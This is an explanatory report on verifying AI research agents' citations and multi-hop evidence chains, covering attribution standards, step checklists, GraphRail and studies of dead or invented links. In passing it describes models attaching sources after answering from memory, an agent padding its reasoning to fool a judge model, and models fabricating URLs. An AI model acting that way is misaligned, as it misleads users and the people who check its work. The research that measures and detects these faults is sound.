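# Citations and Evidence Chains as a Check on Language-Model Research Answers

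## What a research answer contains and which parts can be checked

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, opens and reads pages over many turns, and then writes an answer to a question. The answer includes citations, which are links beside its sentences to the pages that should support them. People use research agents for legal and scientific research, market analysis and ordinary fact-finding. Language models can write fluent sentences that are false, and a reader who did not do the searching cannot identify them from the prose alone. Citation checking means comparing the sentences of an answer with the pages it cites. If a question has several steps, the check also covers those steps. The agent has to name each person, place or thing it found along the way, cite a page for each, and connect them to the final answer.

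### How a research agent works

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, describe a common design. The model writes some reasoning, then issues a tool call, which is a short command that outside software carries out. The software returns a result, the model reads it, and the cycle starts again. They write the record of a run with T turns as

$$\mathcal{H} = (\tau_1, a_1, o_1, \tau_2, a_2, o_2, \dots, \tau_T, a_T)$$

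Here τ is the reasoning at a given turn, a is the action, and o is the observation, which is the text the tool returned. The full record is called the trajectory. It ends with an action, the final response to the user.

The agent has three tools. Search takes a query and returns a list of pages, each with a title, an address and a snippet. Open fetches an address and, in this set-up, shows the first 10,000 characters of the page. Find looks for a keyword in the opened page and returns the text around each match, so the agent can reach material further down. An agent may therefore cite a long page after reading only a few paragraphs of it. OpenAI's current documentation for its web search tool lists the same three actions, called search, open_page and find_in_page, so commercial systems work in much the same way.

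*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the agent searches for the phrase and finds two pages. One contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", while the other only mentions Berlin in praise of its nightlife. In the format that Zhang and colleagues use, the final response gives an explanation with a page address after each factual sentence, followed by the exact answer, "Berlin". A program can compare the exact answer with a reference answer, if one is available. Citation checking applies to the explanation.

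That question doesn't require an agent. Agents are more useful for multi-hop questions, which describe at least one thing without naming it, so the agent must identify it before finding the answer. A simple example is "Which river flows through the capital of Germany?", where the agent must identify Berlin before it can find the Spree.

Berlin is the hidden entity in that question, which describes it without naming it. Realistic questions have many more hidden entities. In the runs Zhang and colleagues published, the agents took 21 to 54 rounds, and OpenAI's deep research guide warns developers that a task can take tens of minutes.

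Developers who use OpenAI's system receive a list of the searches the model ran, the pages it opened and the searches it made within those pages, followed by the answer with inline citations. They can also request a list of every URL the model consulted. OpenAI notes that this list is often longer than the list of citations. A claim in the answer may therefore have come from a page that the answer doesn't cite.

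### Five questions about a cited claim

Suppose the response contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" with a link after it. A checker can ask five things about it:

- Does the source exist?
- Is it on the topic of the claim?
- Does it support the claim, so that a reader of the source would accept that it states or implies the claim?
- Did it influence the claim, so that the model wrote the sentence at least partly because of what the page contains?
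- Is the claim true?

Almost any combination of answers is possible. The table adds two cases to the original example: an invented address, and a page that wrongly gives Bonn, the capital of West Germany until 1990, as the capital of Germany today.

| What happened | Exists? | On topic? | Supports? | Influenced? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the page about the capital and writes "Berlin" from it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
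| The model answers "Berlin" from memory, then attaches the page about the capital | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model answers "Berlin" from memory, then attaches the night-life page | Yes | Loosely | No | No | Yes |
| The model answers "Berlin" from memory and invents an address | No | – | – | No | Yes |
| The agent reads the careless page and writes "Bonn" from it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

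Existence, topic and support build on one another, since a page must exist to have a topic, and a page on a different topic will rarely support the claim. Influence and truth are more independent. The night-life page could have influenced the answer without supporting it, if its repeated mention of Berlin made the model more likely to write that word. In the Bonn case, the agent did everything one could ask except doubt its source, and the answer is still wrong.

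The first two rows of the table produce exactly the same response, so a reader cannot tell them apart from the response alone. Wallat and colleagues call the second post-rationalization, meaning that the model already has an answer and looks for a document that agrees with it. The trajectory helps a little, because a page that the agent never retrieved cannot have shaped the claim during that run. But retrieving a page does not show that the model relied on it, and the capital of Germany appears many times in any large language model's training data.

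In the Berlin example, it hardly matters where the sentence came from, as long as the page supports it. It matters more in law and medicine, the fields Wallat and colleagues have in mind, where the documents are complex and a checker may struggle to judge whether they support the answer. A reader who assumes that the answer came from those documents may trust it too much.

Citation correctness means that the cited source supports the claim. Citation faithfulness means that the source both supports the claim and influenced it. Truthfulness means that the claim matches the world, whether or not any source supports it. Some authors use "faithfulness" for what this report calls citation correctness.

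A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested reports by 14 models for whether the links worked, whether the cited pages were on topic, and whether they supported the claims. For the frontier models, meaning the strongest commercial ones in the test, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. With GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of pages were on topic, but only 48% of claims were supported. A claim failed the support test if the page contradicted it, did not mention it, or left the matter uncertain.

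### What "according to this source" commits one to

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines what it means for a source to support a statement. Its standard, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), applies to standalone propositions, which are declarative sentences that a reader can interpret once the time is fixed. Suppose a system supplies a proposition s along with one or more passages P. Then s at time t is attributable to P if and only if an ordinary hearer would affirm, at a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to P, s".

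The test gives the expected results for the two pages about Berlin. "According to the first page, the capital of Germany is Berlin" accurately reports that page. It would be inaccurate to attribute the same statement to the night-life page, even though the hearer knows that Berlin is the capital.

Answers often consist of fragments, which cannot be tested as they stand. The full definition therefore uses what linguists call an explicature, a paraphrase that stands alone and keeps the meaning the words have in context. When the question asks for the capital of Germany, the explicature of "Berlin" is "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the checker tests that sentence. If the meaning remains unclear, the answer fails before anyone looks at the source.

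Rashkin and colleagues give the example of the sentence "he was 25 years old", about George Harrison when the album "Wonderwall Music" was released. The source passage gives Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. The hearer subtracts one date from the other and accepts the claim. Support therefore covers what a source implies as well as what it states, and the passages in P may jointly support a claim.

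How much a passage implies is a matter of judgement. A passage that gives the running times of three films supports a claim about the length of "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy only for someone who knows that these films are the trilogy. The "ordinary hearer" is an idealization, and actual raters have different background knowledge. After training, pairs of raters in the study agreed on attribution in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the dataset. Their instructions required the source to support every part of the answer, so a page that dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904 does not support the answer "late 1904".

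A person who writes "according to this page" vouches only for reporting the page accurately. If a page wrongly gives Bonn as the capital of Germany, "According to this page, the capital of Germany is Bonn" is still a correct report. Under the AIS instructions, raters therefore ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy. Conversely, one answer in the study correctly dated the musical "Carousel" to 1945 but failed because the cited passage did not give the year.

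Rashkin and colleagues leave truth out of their definition. They treat the source as given and assign its quality to a separate evaluation, so judging factuality would require both evaluations. I think the practical case for this is good, because a rater can judge support by comparing two texts, whereas judging the truth of a technical claim may require expertise and further searching. But a pass means less than it seems to, and they call verification against a known source "necessary but not sufficient" for good generated text. The definition also leaves out influence. The system must supply P together with s, but P need not have affected how the system wrote s.

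### Where cited answers came from

Cited answers began largely as a way to make raters' work easier. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only browser, where they could search, follow links, find text on a page, scroll and quote. Each quotation was saved with its page's title and domain, and the model then wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations. Raters had to judge whether the answers were accurate, which without references would have required "a difficult and subjective process of independent research".

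A few months later, DeepMind presented GopherCite in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). It browsed less than WebGPT, only forwarding the user's question to Google Search, but it was more exact about evidence. Each answer came with a quotation, and the software restricted the model's output so that the quotation had to match the retrieved document word for word. This guaranteed that the quoted text existed in the document. Human raters then judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

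Menick and colleagues defined support slightly differently from AIS. A GopherCite rater who knew that an answer was false had to mark it as unsupported, so the answer "Bonn" would pass under AIS but fail with a rater who knew it was wrong. Menick and colleagues also did not try to guarantee that the quotation was the reason for the claim, and they warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

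Google released Gemini Deep Research in late 2024, and OpenAI released its own Deep Research in February 2025. Benchmarks for such systems scored the quality of the reports and how well the citations supported them, but did not check whether the cited URLs existed, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

The hope is that checking a cited passage takes less work than redoing the research. Nakano and colleagues argued that people find it much easier to judge how well a set of sources supports a claim than to judge whether an arbitrary claim is accurate. They also argued that the procedure for judging support can be made less ambiguous, so raters agree more often. Timings recorded by Rashkin and colleagues support the idea that checking is faster. Practised raters took an average of 73 seconds for an answer in a conversation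 and 264 seconds for a summary of a news article, while a deep research run can take tens of minutes.

Those raters worked with a single source, but agents now cite many. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini alone produced 1,272 cited passages. At 73 seconds per passage, one person would need about 26 hours to check them all. Researchers therefore leave most of the checking to a second language model, called a judge, which decides whether a source is relevant or supports a claim. The reliability of the check then depends on the judge's accuracy.

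Nakano and colleagues called references "far from a panacea" because training on raters' approval encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even when those references do not fairly represent the evidence.

Citations also save the reader more work when they cover more of the steps that led to the answer. Suppose an agent is asked which river flows through the capital of Germany, answers "the Spree", and cites a page about rivers in Berlin. The page supports the claim that the Spree flows through Berlin, and the reader supplies the missing step, that Berlin is the capital of Germany, without noticing. The reader cannot do that when the question depends on identifying ten unnamed entities, so if the answer cites a page only for the last step, the reader has to redo most of the research.

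## Breaking a question into steps with named intermediate entities

An agent can reach the right answer to a multi-hop question without doing most of the research. It may guess a hidden entity, or ignore it and work only from the last part of the question. Comparing the final answer with a reference answer doesn't detect either shortcut. To find skipped steps, a checker needs a list of the steps the question requires and must look for each one in the agent's work.

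### Correct answers with faulty steps

Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, counted how often correct answers come from faulty research. They ran Search-R1, an open-source search agent, on 500 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Human reviewers then examined each run, using draft labels from a language model as a guide. They marked a run as error-free if its reasoning was valid and based on the retrieved evidence.

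| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers, share of all runs | 56.2% | 38.8% | 11.2% |
| Error-free runs, share of all runs | 45.2% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Error-free runs, share of runs with a correct answer | 80.4% | 44.9% | 56.3% |
| Average number of steps | 2.57 | 3.53 | 3.58 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, more than half of the correct answers came from runs with at least one error. The figure for MuSiQue is less certain, because the agent answered only about 56 of those questions correctly.

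In runs with correct answers, the most common fault on HotpotQA and MuSiQue was a claim with no evidence, which occurred in 11.3% and 31.0% of those runs. On 2WikiMultihopQA the share was 21.6%, and in another 29.9% the agent drew its conclusion from an irrelevant document. The dataset's design may explain part of this, because about half of its questions compare two things, as in "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" An agent that gets one director wrong still has a fair chance of picking the right film.

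In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Search-R1 and the base model it was trained from, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Commercial research agents use much larger models, so the percentages above do not apply to them.

Shao and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and reasoning across 28,493 runs on seven datasets. A judge model marked whether the retrieved evidence supported each reasoning step. The base model with a few worked examples in its prompt had the highest average share of supported steps, at only 0.27. Several agents with further training gave better answers but had a lower share of supported steps. The average was low partly because plans for the next search counted as steps, and these scored below 0.2 for every agent. Search-R1's summaries of what it had retrieved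 scored 0.63.

### GraphRail

Jeon and colleagues also built a tool, GraphRail, that tries to locate the faulty step. It compares the question, the retrieved documents and the agent's reasoning by converting all three into triples. A triple consists of a head, a relation and an object, such as (Berlin, capital of, Germany). Things that the question leaves unnamed get placeholders. The question "Which river flows through the capital of Germany?" would become two triples:

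- (ENT1, capital of, Germany)
- (ENT2, flows through, ENT1)

A small language model extracts the triples, but it does not judge whether the agent is right. A program does the comparison by looking for a document triple and a reasoning triple that match each question triple. It gives each known part of the question triple a similarity score and keeps the lowest:

$$A(q, c) = \min_{f} s_f(q, c)$$

Here q is the question triple, c is the candidate, and f ranges over the known parts. The program accepts a match if the result is at least 0.60. Taking the minimum keeps a good match on one part from hiding a bad match on another. For example, the triple (Paris, capital of, France) has the right relation for the first question triple but the wrong country. When a match fills a placeholder, the program copies the value into the other triples that contain that placeholder.

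The program then assigns each question triple one of six diagnoses. It tries them in the order below and stops at the first that applies. The examples use the triple about the capital of Germany.

| Diagnosis | Retrieved documents | Agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Give Berlin | Gives Bonn |
| Unsupported | Do not give the capital | Gives Berlin |
| Grounded | Give Berlin | Gives Berlin |
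| Unused | Give Berlin | Does not mention the capital |
| Open | Do not give the capital | Notes that the capital is still unknown |
| Missing | Do not give the capital | Does not mention the capital |

When GraphRail reviews a finished run, it compares each claim only with documents that the agent had retrieved before making it. The tool flags the whole run if any claim is unsupported or contradicted by the evidence, or if a required step is missing at the end. It does not count an unused document as an error, but it does count a true claim from the model's memory, because the documents available at that point did not support it.

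Jeon and colleagues compared GraphRail with three judge models. Recall is the share of faulty runs that a checker flags, and precision is the share of flagged runs that are faulty. The table lists recall and then precision for Search-R1. Its last row, calculated from the reviewers' labels, shows the scores a checker would get by flagging every run.

| Checker | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
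|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRail, 4-billion-parameter extractor | 96.0% / 58.1% | 90.8% / 87.4% | 98.5% / 94.3% |
| Self-RAG | 60.9% / 66.5% | 78.9% / 87.4% | 87.0% / 95.6% |
| IBM Granite | 63.1% / 73.9% | 86.7% / 92.3% | 79.7% / 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.2% / 82.8% | 62.2% / 97.0% | 61.2% / 98.0% |
| Flagging every run | 100% / 54.8% | 100% / 82.6% | 100% / 93.8% |

GraphRail misses far fewer faulty runs than the judges do, largely because it flags almost every run. On HotpotQA, the percentages imply that it flagged about 453 of the 500 runs, including about 190 of the 226 that the reviewers considered error-free. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly flagged only about 32 runs but missed about 120 of the 274 faulty ones. Jeon and colleagues rank the checkers by F6, which combines precision and recall but gives recall much more weight, and GraphRail comes first on every dataset. Flagging every HotpotQA run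 would give an F6 of 97.8, compared with GraphRail's 94.3.

The diagnoses seem to contain useful information about individual steps. When Jeon and colleagues gave them to Search-R1 during its runs, its accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 38.8% to as much as 46.4%. The same feedback made ReAct, another agent design, less accurate on two of the three datasets. GraphRail therefore looks more useful for suggesting which parts of a run to check than for deciding whether to trust the run.

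### The shortcut problem in multi-hop datasets

Before search agents became common, researchers had found that models could answer correctly without the intended reasoning. HotpotQA, from 2018, contains about 113,000 questions based on English Wikipedia. Each question requires several documents in principle, and the dataset marks the sentences relevant to the answer, as *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) describes. In the usual test, a model receives ten paragraphs, two with the necessary information and eight distractors.

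Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine facts from two of them. It still scored 67 out of 100 on F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. That was close to the scores of the best multi-hop models of the time.

One example question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a nature reserve was meant to protect. The model is supposed to identify the reserve's animal as the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs provided with the question is about an animal, so a model can find the name without using any information about the reserve.

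Min and colleagues examined 100 questions that were supposed to link two paragraphs, and found that only 27 required multi-hop reasoning. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak. Searching the whole web may remove that shortcut, since a question about an animal's former name, for example, could match many animals. But in 26 questions, part of the description was redundant regardless of the distractors. One asked about the founder of Kaiser Ventures and added that this person was an American industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so a model could ignore the rest of the description, and a research agent searching the web can do the same.

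*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) used the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where a model can locate the answer in a single hop, and added misleading documents to HotpotQA to block them. Other researchers built new datasets. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, objected that picking out relevant sentences does not test whether a model can reason from one to the next. Their dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, therefore gives the reasoning path for every question as a set of triples. One question asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. Its evidence consists of two triples:

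- (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl)
- (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl)

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joined single-hop questions so that each step depended on the answer to another. The resulting dataset has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, and a single-hop model scored 30 points lower on it than on earlier datasets. The dataset also includes the questions split into their parts, with placeholders such as #1 standing for earlier answers, as *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) explains. The question about the river in Germany's capital becomes "What is the capital of Germany?" followed by "Which river flows through #1?"

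Better questions make shortcuts fail more often, but they do not show what an agent did in a particular run. Search-R1 got few MuSiQue questions right, and more than 40% of its correct answers still involved an error.

### How to write the constraints

Zhang and colleagues turn the question itself into a checklist. They ask a language model to split it into constraints, which are factual statements that each cover a single hop. E0 stands for the final answer, while E1, E2 and so on stand for the other hidden entities. Every constraint must contain at least one entity and be a clear, grammatical sentence. The model must not guess who or what any placeholder refers to. For a question q, the result is a set of hidden entities and a list of constraints:

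$$\mathcal{E}_q = \{e_0, e_1, \dots, e_n\}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_q = \{r_1, \dots, r_m\}$$

Each constraint r consists of a statement and the hidden entities that appear in it. Zhang and colleagues produce the list of constraints before any agent attempts the question and leave it unchanged, so every answer must meet the same requirements.

The ban on guessing matters because the model that writes the checklist has not done any research. If it wrote the wrong city into a constraint, every agent that found the right one would fail. Even a correct guess would be a problem, because the checklist would supply a name the agent was supposed to find.

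A person can also follow this procedure by hand. They first label the thing the question asks for as E0. They then give each other hidden entity its own placeholder, and reuse it whenever the question refers back to that entity with words such as "this city". Next, they write one constraint for each link between two things, and one for each further description that helps to identify them. Finally, they check that every constraint connects to E0 through shared placeholders, because an unconnected constraint cannot form part of an evidence chain, however well an agent supports it.

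Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a long question. It starts with an organization that raises money for three health organizations. One of these is a hospital that later moved to the site of a religious college in a city with famous stone buildings. The city's buses serve a royal military school and connect to an intercity depot, from which a traveller can reach a major highway. A scenic section of the highway later became a separate road. The question is who took over oversight of that road in the early 1970s.

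The following nine constraints are an illustration, and are not Zhang and colleagues' own list:

1. E1 raises money for three health organizations, one of which is E2.
2. E2 is a medical establishment whose name suggests a "God's guesthouse".
3. E2 later occupied the site of E3, a former religious college in the city E4.
4. E4 became famous for its stone buildings after a major fire, and was once a country's capital.
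5. E5, the public transit system of E4, serves E6, a royal military school.
6. E5 connects to E7, an intercity bus depot on a boulevard that bears the name of a historical figure.
7. E7 gives access to E8, a major numbered highway that runs east to west.
8. A scenic section of E8 beside a large international river later became a separate road, E9.
9. E0 took over the oversight of E9 in the early 1970s.

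One of the agents whose answers Zhang and colleagues print identified all ten entities:

| Placeholder | Identity |
|---|---|
| E0 | St. Lawrence Parks Commission |
| E1 | University Hospitals Kingston Foundation |
| E2 | Hotel-Dieu Hospital |
| E3 | Regiopolis College |
| E4 | Kingston, Ontario |
| E5 | Kingston Transit |
| E6 | Royal Military College of Canada |
| E7 | Kingston Bus Terminal |
| E8 | Highway 401 |
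| E9 | Thousand Islands Parkway |

Constraints 8 and 9 in the list allow a shortcut. They describe the road and what happened to it without mentioning the hospital, the city or the depot, so an agent that recognizes the Thousand Islands Parkway from its description can look up who runs it and stop there. Another agent in the paper took a similar shortcut and gave the correct answer without identifying the city.

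### Where the list of steps comes from

Constraints written from the question require no answer key. They also allow answers that the question's author did not expect, because Zhang and colleagues do not require the entities an agent names to match the ones used to build the question. The agent could use a different hospital if it fitted the description and the evidence supported it.

The alternative is to start from a list of the correct entities. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, obtained such lists almost for free. Developers often produce training questions automatically, by taking facts about known entities and replacing the names with vague descriptions. Zhao and colleagues kept the names, and measured how many of them appeared in the agent's reasoning. With m entities on the list for a question, the match rate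 for run i is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{|E^{(i)}_{\text{matched}}|}{m}$$

They called their training method E-GRPO. Before using it, they ran an agent eight times on each question to test whether the match rate was related to correctness. On 1,939 questions, the correct runs matched more entities on average than the incorrect runs, and on 487 they matched fewer.

An entity counts as matched only if its exact full name appears in the agent's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues exclude the text of search results because an agent may retrieve a page containing the right name and never use it. They had also tried using a language model to judge matches, but the agent learned to pad its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases, and the judge credited it with entities it had not named.

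Exact matching is harder to game, but it can still credit a step the agent has not completed. One of their questions describes a naval officer who led a polar expedition on a ship named after an Austrian admiral, later proposed an international scientific initiative, and received an honour from a British geographical society. The answer is Karl Weyprecht, and the list of correct entities contains the ship *Tegetthoff*, the International Polar Year and the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal.

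In one run, the agent answered with Julius von Payer, who co-led the expedition with Weyprecht. It never named the International Polar Year, the initiative Weyprecht proposed. It had written the medal's full name, but only as an example of the honours it planned to look for. The formula gives this run two thirds of the available credit.

Exact matching also misses abbreviations and alternative spellings. Zhao and colleagues later had a language model produce five to ten variants of each name, and found that matches against this longer list correlated more closely with correct answers. Neither version includes a check of citations, so an agent can get full credit for names that it never supported with a page. The method also depends on a list that exists only for questions someone built from known entities, so a person who asks a research agent a new question can't use it.

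Both methods have most often been used on questions that describe the route in some detail. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) argues that such questions reveal too much, and distinguishes two kinds of hint. One kind specifies which relations to follow and in what order, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" The other lists attributes of the answer, for example that he is a former footballer, presents a radio programme and is at least 20 years older than his wife, so the agent only has to find someone who fits. The version without hints is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?"

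The intended steps to that answer go through Cornes's brother Chad, Chad's stepmother Nicole and Nicole's husband Graham. The question names none of them, so a list of constraints based on its wording would contain only "E0 is the father of Kane Cornes". The question about the Earl of Exeter has the same problem, because it does not mention the 6th Earl. Whoever built the dataset has to supply the steps for such questions.

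The team behind *Demystifying Deep Search* began with pairs of Wikipedia pages, one for the subject of a question and one for its answer. They removed the direct link between the two and searched for the shortest other path through Wikipedia's links. Each link on the path supplied one piece of evidence. They then tested whether a language model, LM, could produce the answer v from the question q and the evidence E:

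$$\text{LM}(q) \neq v, \qquad \text{LM}(q, E) = v, \qquad \text{LM}(q, E \setminus \{e_i\}) \neq v \text{ for every } e_i$$

A question passed only if the model failed to answer it without any evidence, succeeded with all the evidence, and failed again whenever one piece was missing. These checks depend on what the model already knows, so a question that passed in 2025 might not pass with a newer model. Human reviewers kept 200 of the roughly 450 questions that passed. During the test, agents work in a modified copy of Wikipedia that hides each entity on the path until the agent has visited the page before it.

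Even with this degree of control, a question can have more than one valid route. For example, one question is which compilation album contains the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The planned route goes through the single where the song first appeared, but an agent can also find the album in the band's discography. The evaluation therefore gives a judge model the pages the agent visited, and counts a different route as valid if the judge can answer the question from those pages.

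In the Kane Cornes path, the husband of his brother Chad's stepmother is probably Kane's father, but brothers can have different fathers. An agent could support all three steps with good sources and still have to assume that Kane and Chad share a father.

The results show why it helps to record the steps separately from the answer. GPT-5, one of the 25 models tested, all from 2025, had the necessary knowledge for 79% of the questions, either from pages it visited or from memory, but answered only 50.5% correctly. In many of its failures, then, it had the necessary knowledge but did not combine it into a correct answer.

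### Steps of the wrong size, and questions without steps

Two people who split the same question will rarely produce the same list. Constraint 4 in the Kingston example combines the stone buildings, the fire and the city's time as a capital. If the cited pages support everything except the fire, the whole constraint fails, just as it would if the agent had found nothing about the city. Constraint 3 also stretches the one-hop rule, because it covers both the hospital's move and the college's location.

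Splitting constraint 4 into three would give a more precise result, but it would also give the city more weight in the total. An agent with no evidence for any of the three facts would fail 3 of 11 constraints (27%) instead of 1 of 9 (11%) with the same answer. Scores from different lists are therefore hard to compare, even when the lists cover the same question.

Very small steps can also be too easy to satisfy. "E2 is a medical establishment" adds almost nothing once an agent has named a hospital, and a list full of such statements would make weak research look thorough. Splitting a constraint can also change its meaning, so conditions that must hold at the same time belong in the same constraint. The sample list in Zhang and colleagues' instructions includes a constraint that two activists married while both were in a certain European country. If one statement covered the marriage and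 another covered their time in that country, a couple who had married elsewhere could pass both.

The sample list also shows how placeholders can multiply. It gives one to the year an institution was founded, although no other constraint uses that year. An agent that identifies the institution but omits the year still fails the constraint.

Open-ended questions cause a more basic difficulty. "How should a city prepare for heatwaves?" doesn't have a single entity as its answer or describe any hidden ones, so there is nothing to label E0 and no chain to follow. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not transfer directly to questions whose requirements are partly unstated. A language model could still list things that a good answer should cover, such as warning systems and shade. But the list would reflect that model's approach to the subject, and an agent that took a different,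 equally reasonable approach could fail to match it.

For these questions, a checker can compare each statement in the answer with its citation. This shows whether the agent supported what it wrote, but it cannot reveal a step that the agent left out.

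## Checking a single citation against its source

Before comparing a statement with its source, a checker has to make several decisions, and each can change the result. The usual order is:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Decide which claims need a citation.
3. Attach each citation to the claims it should support.
4. Fetch the cited page, which also shows whether the link exists.
5. Test whether the page is on the topic of the claim.
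6. Test whether the page supports the claim.

A person can do all six by hand. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, a program split the reports, attached the citations and fetched the pages, and a judge model read them.

### Splitting the answer into claims

The simplest unit to check is the sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used it in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, where people checked four commercial search engines that write cited answers. They wanted a reproducible unit, and linguists have no clear definition of a claim. But a sentence can contain several claims, and it counts as unsupported if any one of them lacks support. For example, "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" makes two claims, and one citation may follow "glass" and another "plastic".

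Instead of whole sentences, a checker can score atomic claims, which are statements too small to divide further. *ALiiCE* (2024) uses a unit between the two, scoring each citation mark together with the part of the sentence it covers, so claims about glass and plastic in the same sentence get separate results.

Smaller claims make errors easier to locate, but they can lose their context. "Until 1990, Bonn was the capital of West Germany" is true, but careless splitting may leave only "Bonn was the capital", which a checker could easily reject. Similarly, a checker can't verify "It joins the Havel there" without knowing which river and city it refers to. In Rashkin and colleagues' definition of support, the explicature supplies these missing references.

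It is also hard to measure how well a splitter works, because no dataset lists every atomic claim in a text. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes an interface for checking scholarly answers, used a language model to extract claims and compared them with existing lists, so a valid claim could count as an error because the reference list was coarser. Missed claims are the more serious problem for a checker, because nobody compares them with a source.

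### Deciding what needs a citation, and which one it has

Liu and colleagues required a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because generated statements may be wrong and readers differ in what they find obvious. They exempted only statements about the system itself and questions to the user. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) treated every sentence as needing a citation, because almost all the sentences in their data did.

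Research answers also contain conclusions that may not appear on any one page, such as "So the river is the Spree". A checker can test such a conclusion against the pages cited for the steps before it. Marking it as uncited would penalize the agent for stating its conclusion openly.

A citation mark also doesn't show how much text it covers. Suppose an answer reads "The Spree rises in Saxony. It passes Cottbus. It joins the Havel in Berlin", with one link at the end. Liu and colleagues counted only the citations inside a sentence, so the first two sentences would have no citation. Onweller and colleagues built a program that applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, because models often cite this way.

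If the page describes the river's whole course, all three sentences pass under the second rule but only one under the first. If the page mentions only the Havel, the second rule produces two failed citations from a link that may have been meant only for the last sentence. Developers can avoid this problem by making the agent put a link after every factual sentence, as Zhang and colleagues do.

### Fetching the page

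The checker can read the live page, which readers will see when they follow the link, or the text that the agent's tools returned during the run. If the publisher has revised the page since then, a claim may fail against the live page even though it was accurate when the agent wrote it. Saving the retrieved text with its date lets a checker distinguish such a claim from one that was wrong when written.

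Long pages can cause false failures. For the relevance test, Onweller and colleagues gave the judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page, so it could miss a relevant passage later in the text. It makes sense to search the full text for the names and numbers in the claim before recording a failure.

Many publishers also block automated visitors, usually with a 403 error, although a person with a browser or a subscription could read the page. Onweller and colleagues counted these blocked links as failures, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* did not. In its data, 17.0% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a 403. Counting them as failures would have raised that model's rate of dead links from 9.4% to about 26%.

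*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for scientific research agents, gives a claim half credit when its source comes without quoted text and the judge accepts the claim based on the paper's title alone. But a title rarely contains the specific number or date in a claim, so "could not check" would be a more informative result.

### Links that never existed

A dead link can mean that the page has gone or that the model made up the address. The study of reference hallucinations separated the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A program first requested each address and counted the link as non-resolving if the server did not answer or returned an error other than 403. For each non-resolving link, the program then searched the archive for a copy from any date. The study classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, because the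 page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none.

They applied this test to 23,269 links that ten systems produced for 100 research questions. Newer models have since replaced these systems.

| System | Links | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
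| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o Search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

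About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI Deep Research had archived copies, which suggests that the agent found real pages through an out-of-date search index. The four GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o systems produced about 109 dead links in total, none of which had an archived copy. The archive would be unlikely to miss every page if they had been real, so these models probably made up the addresses.

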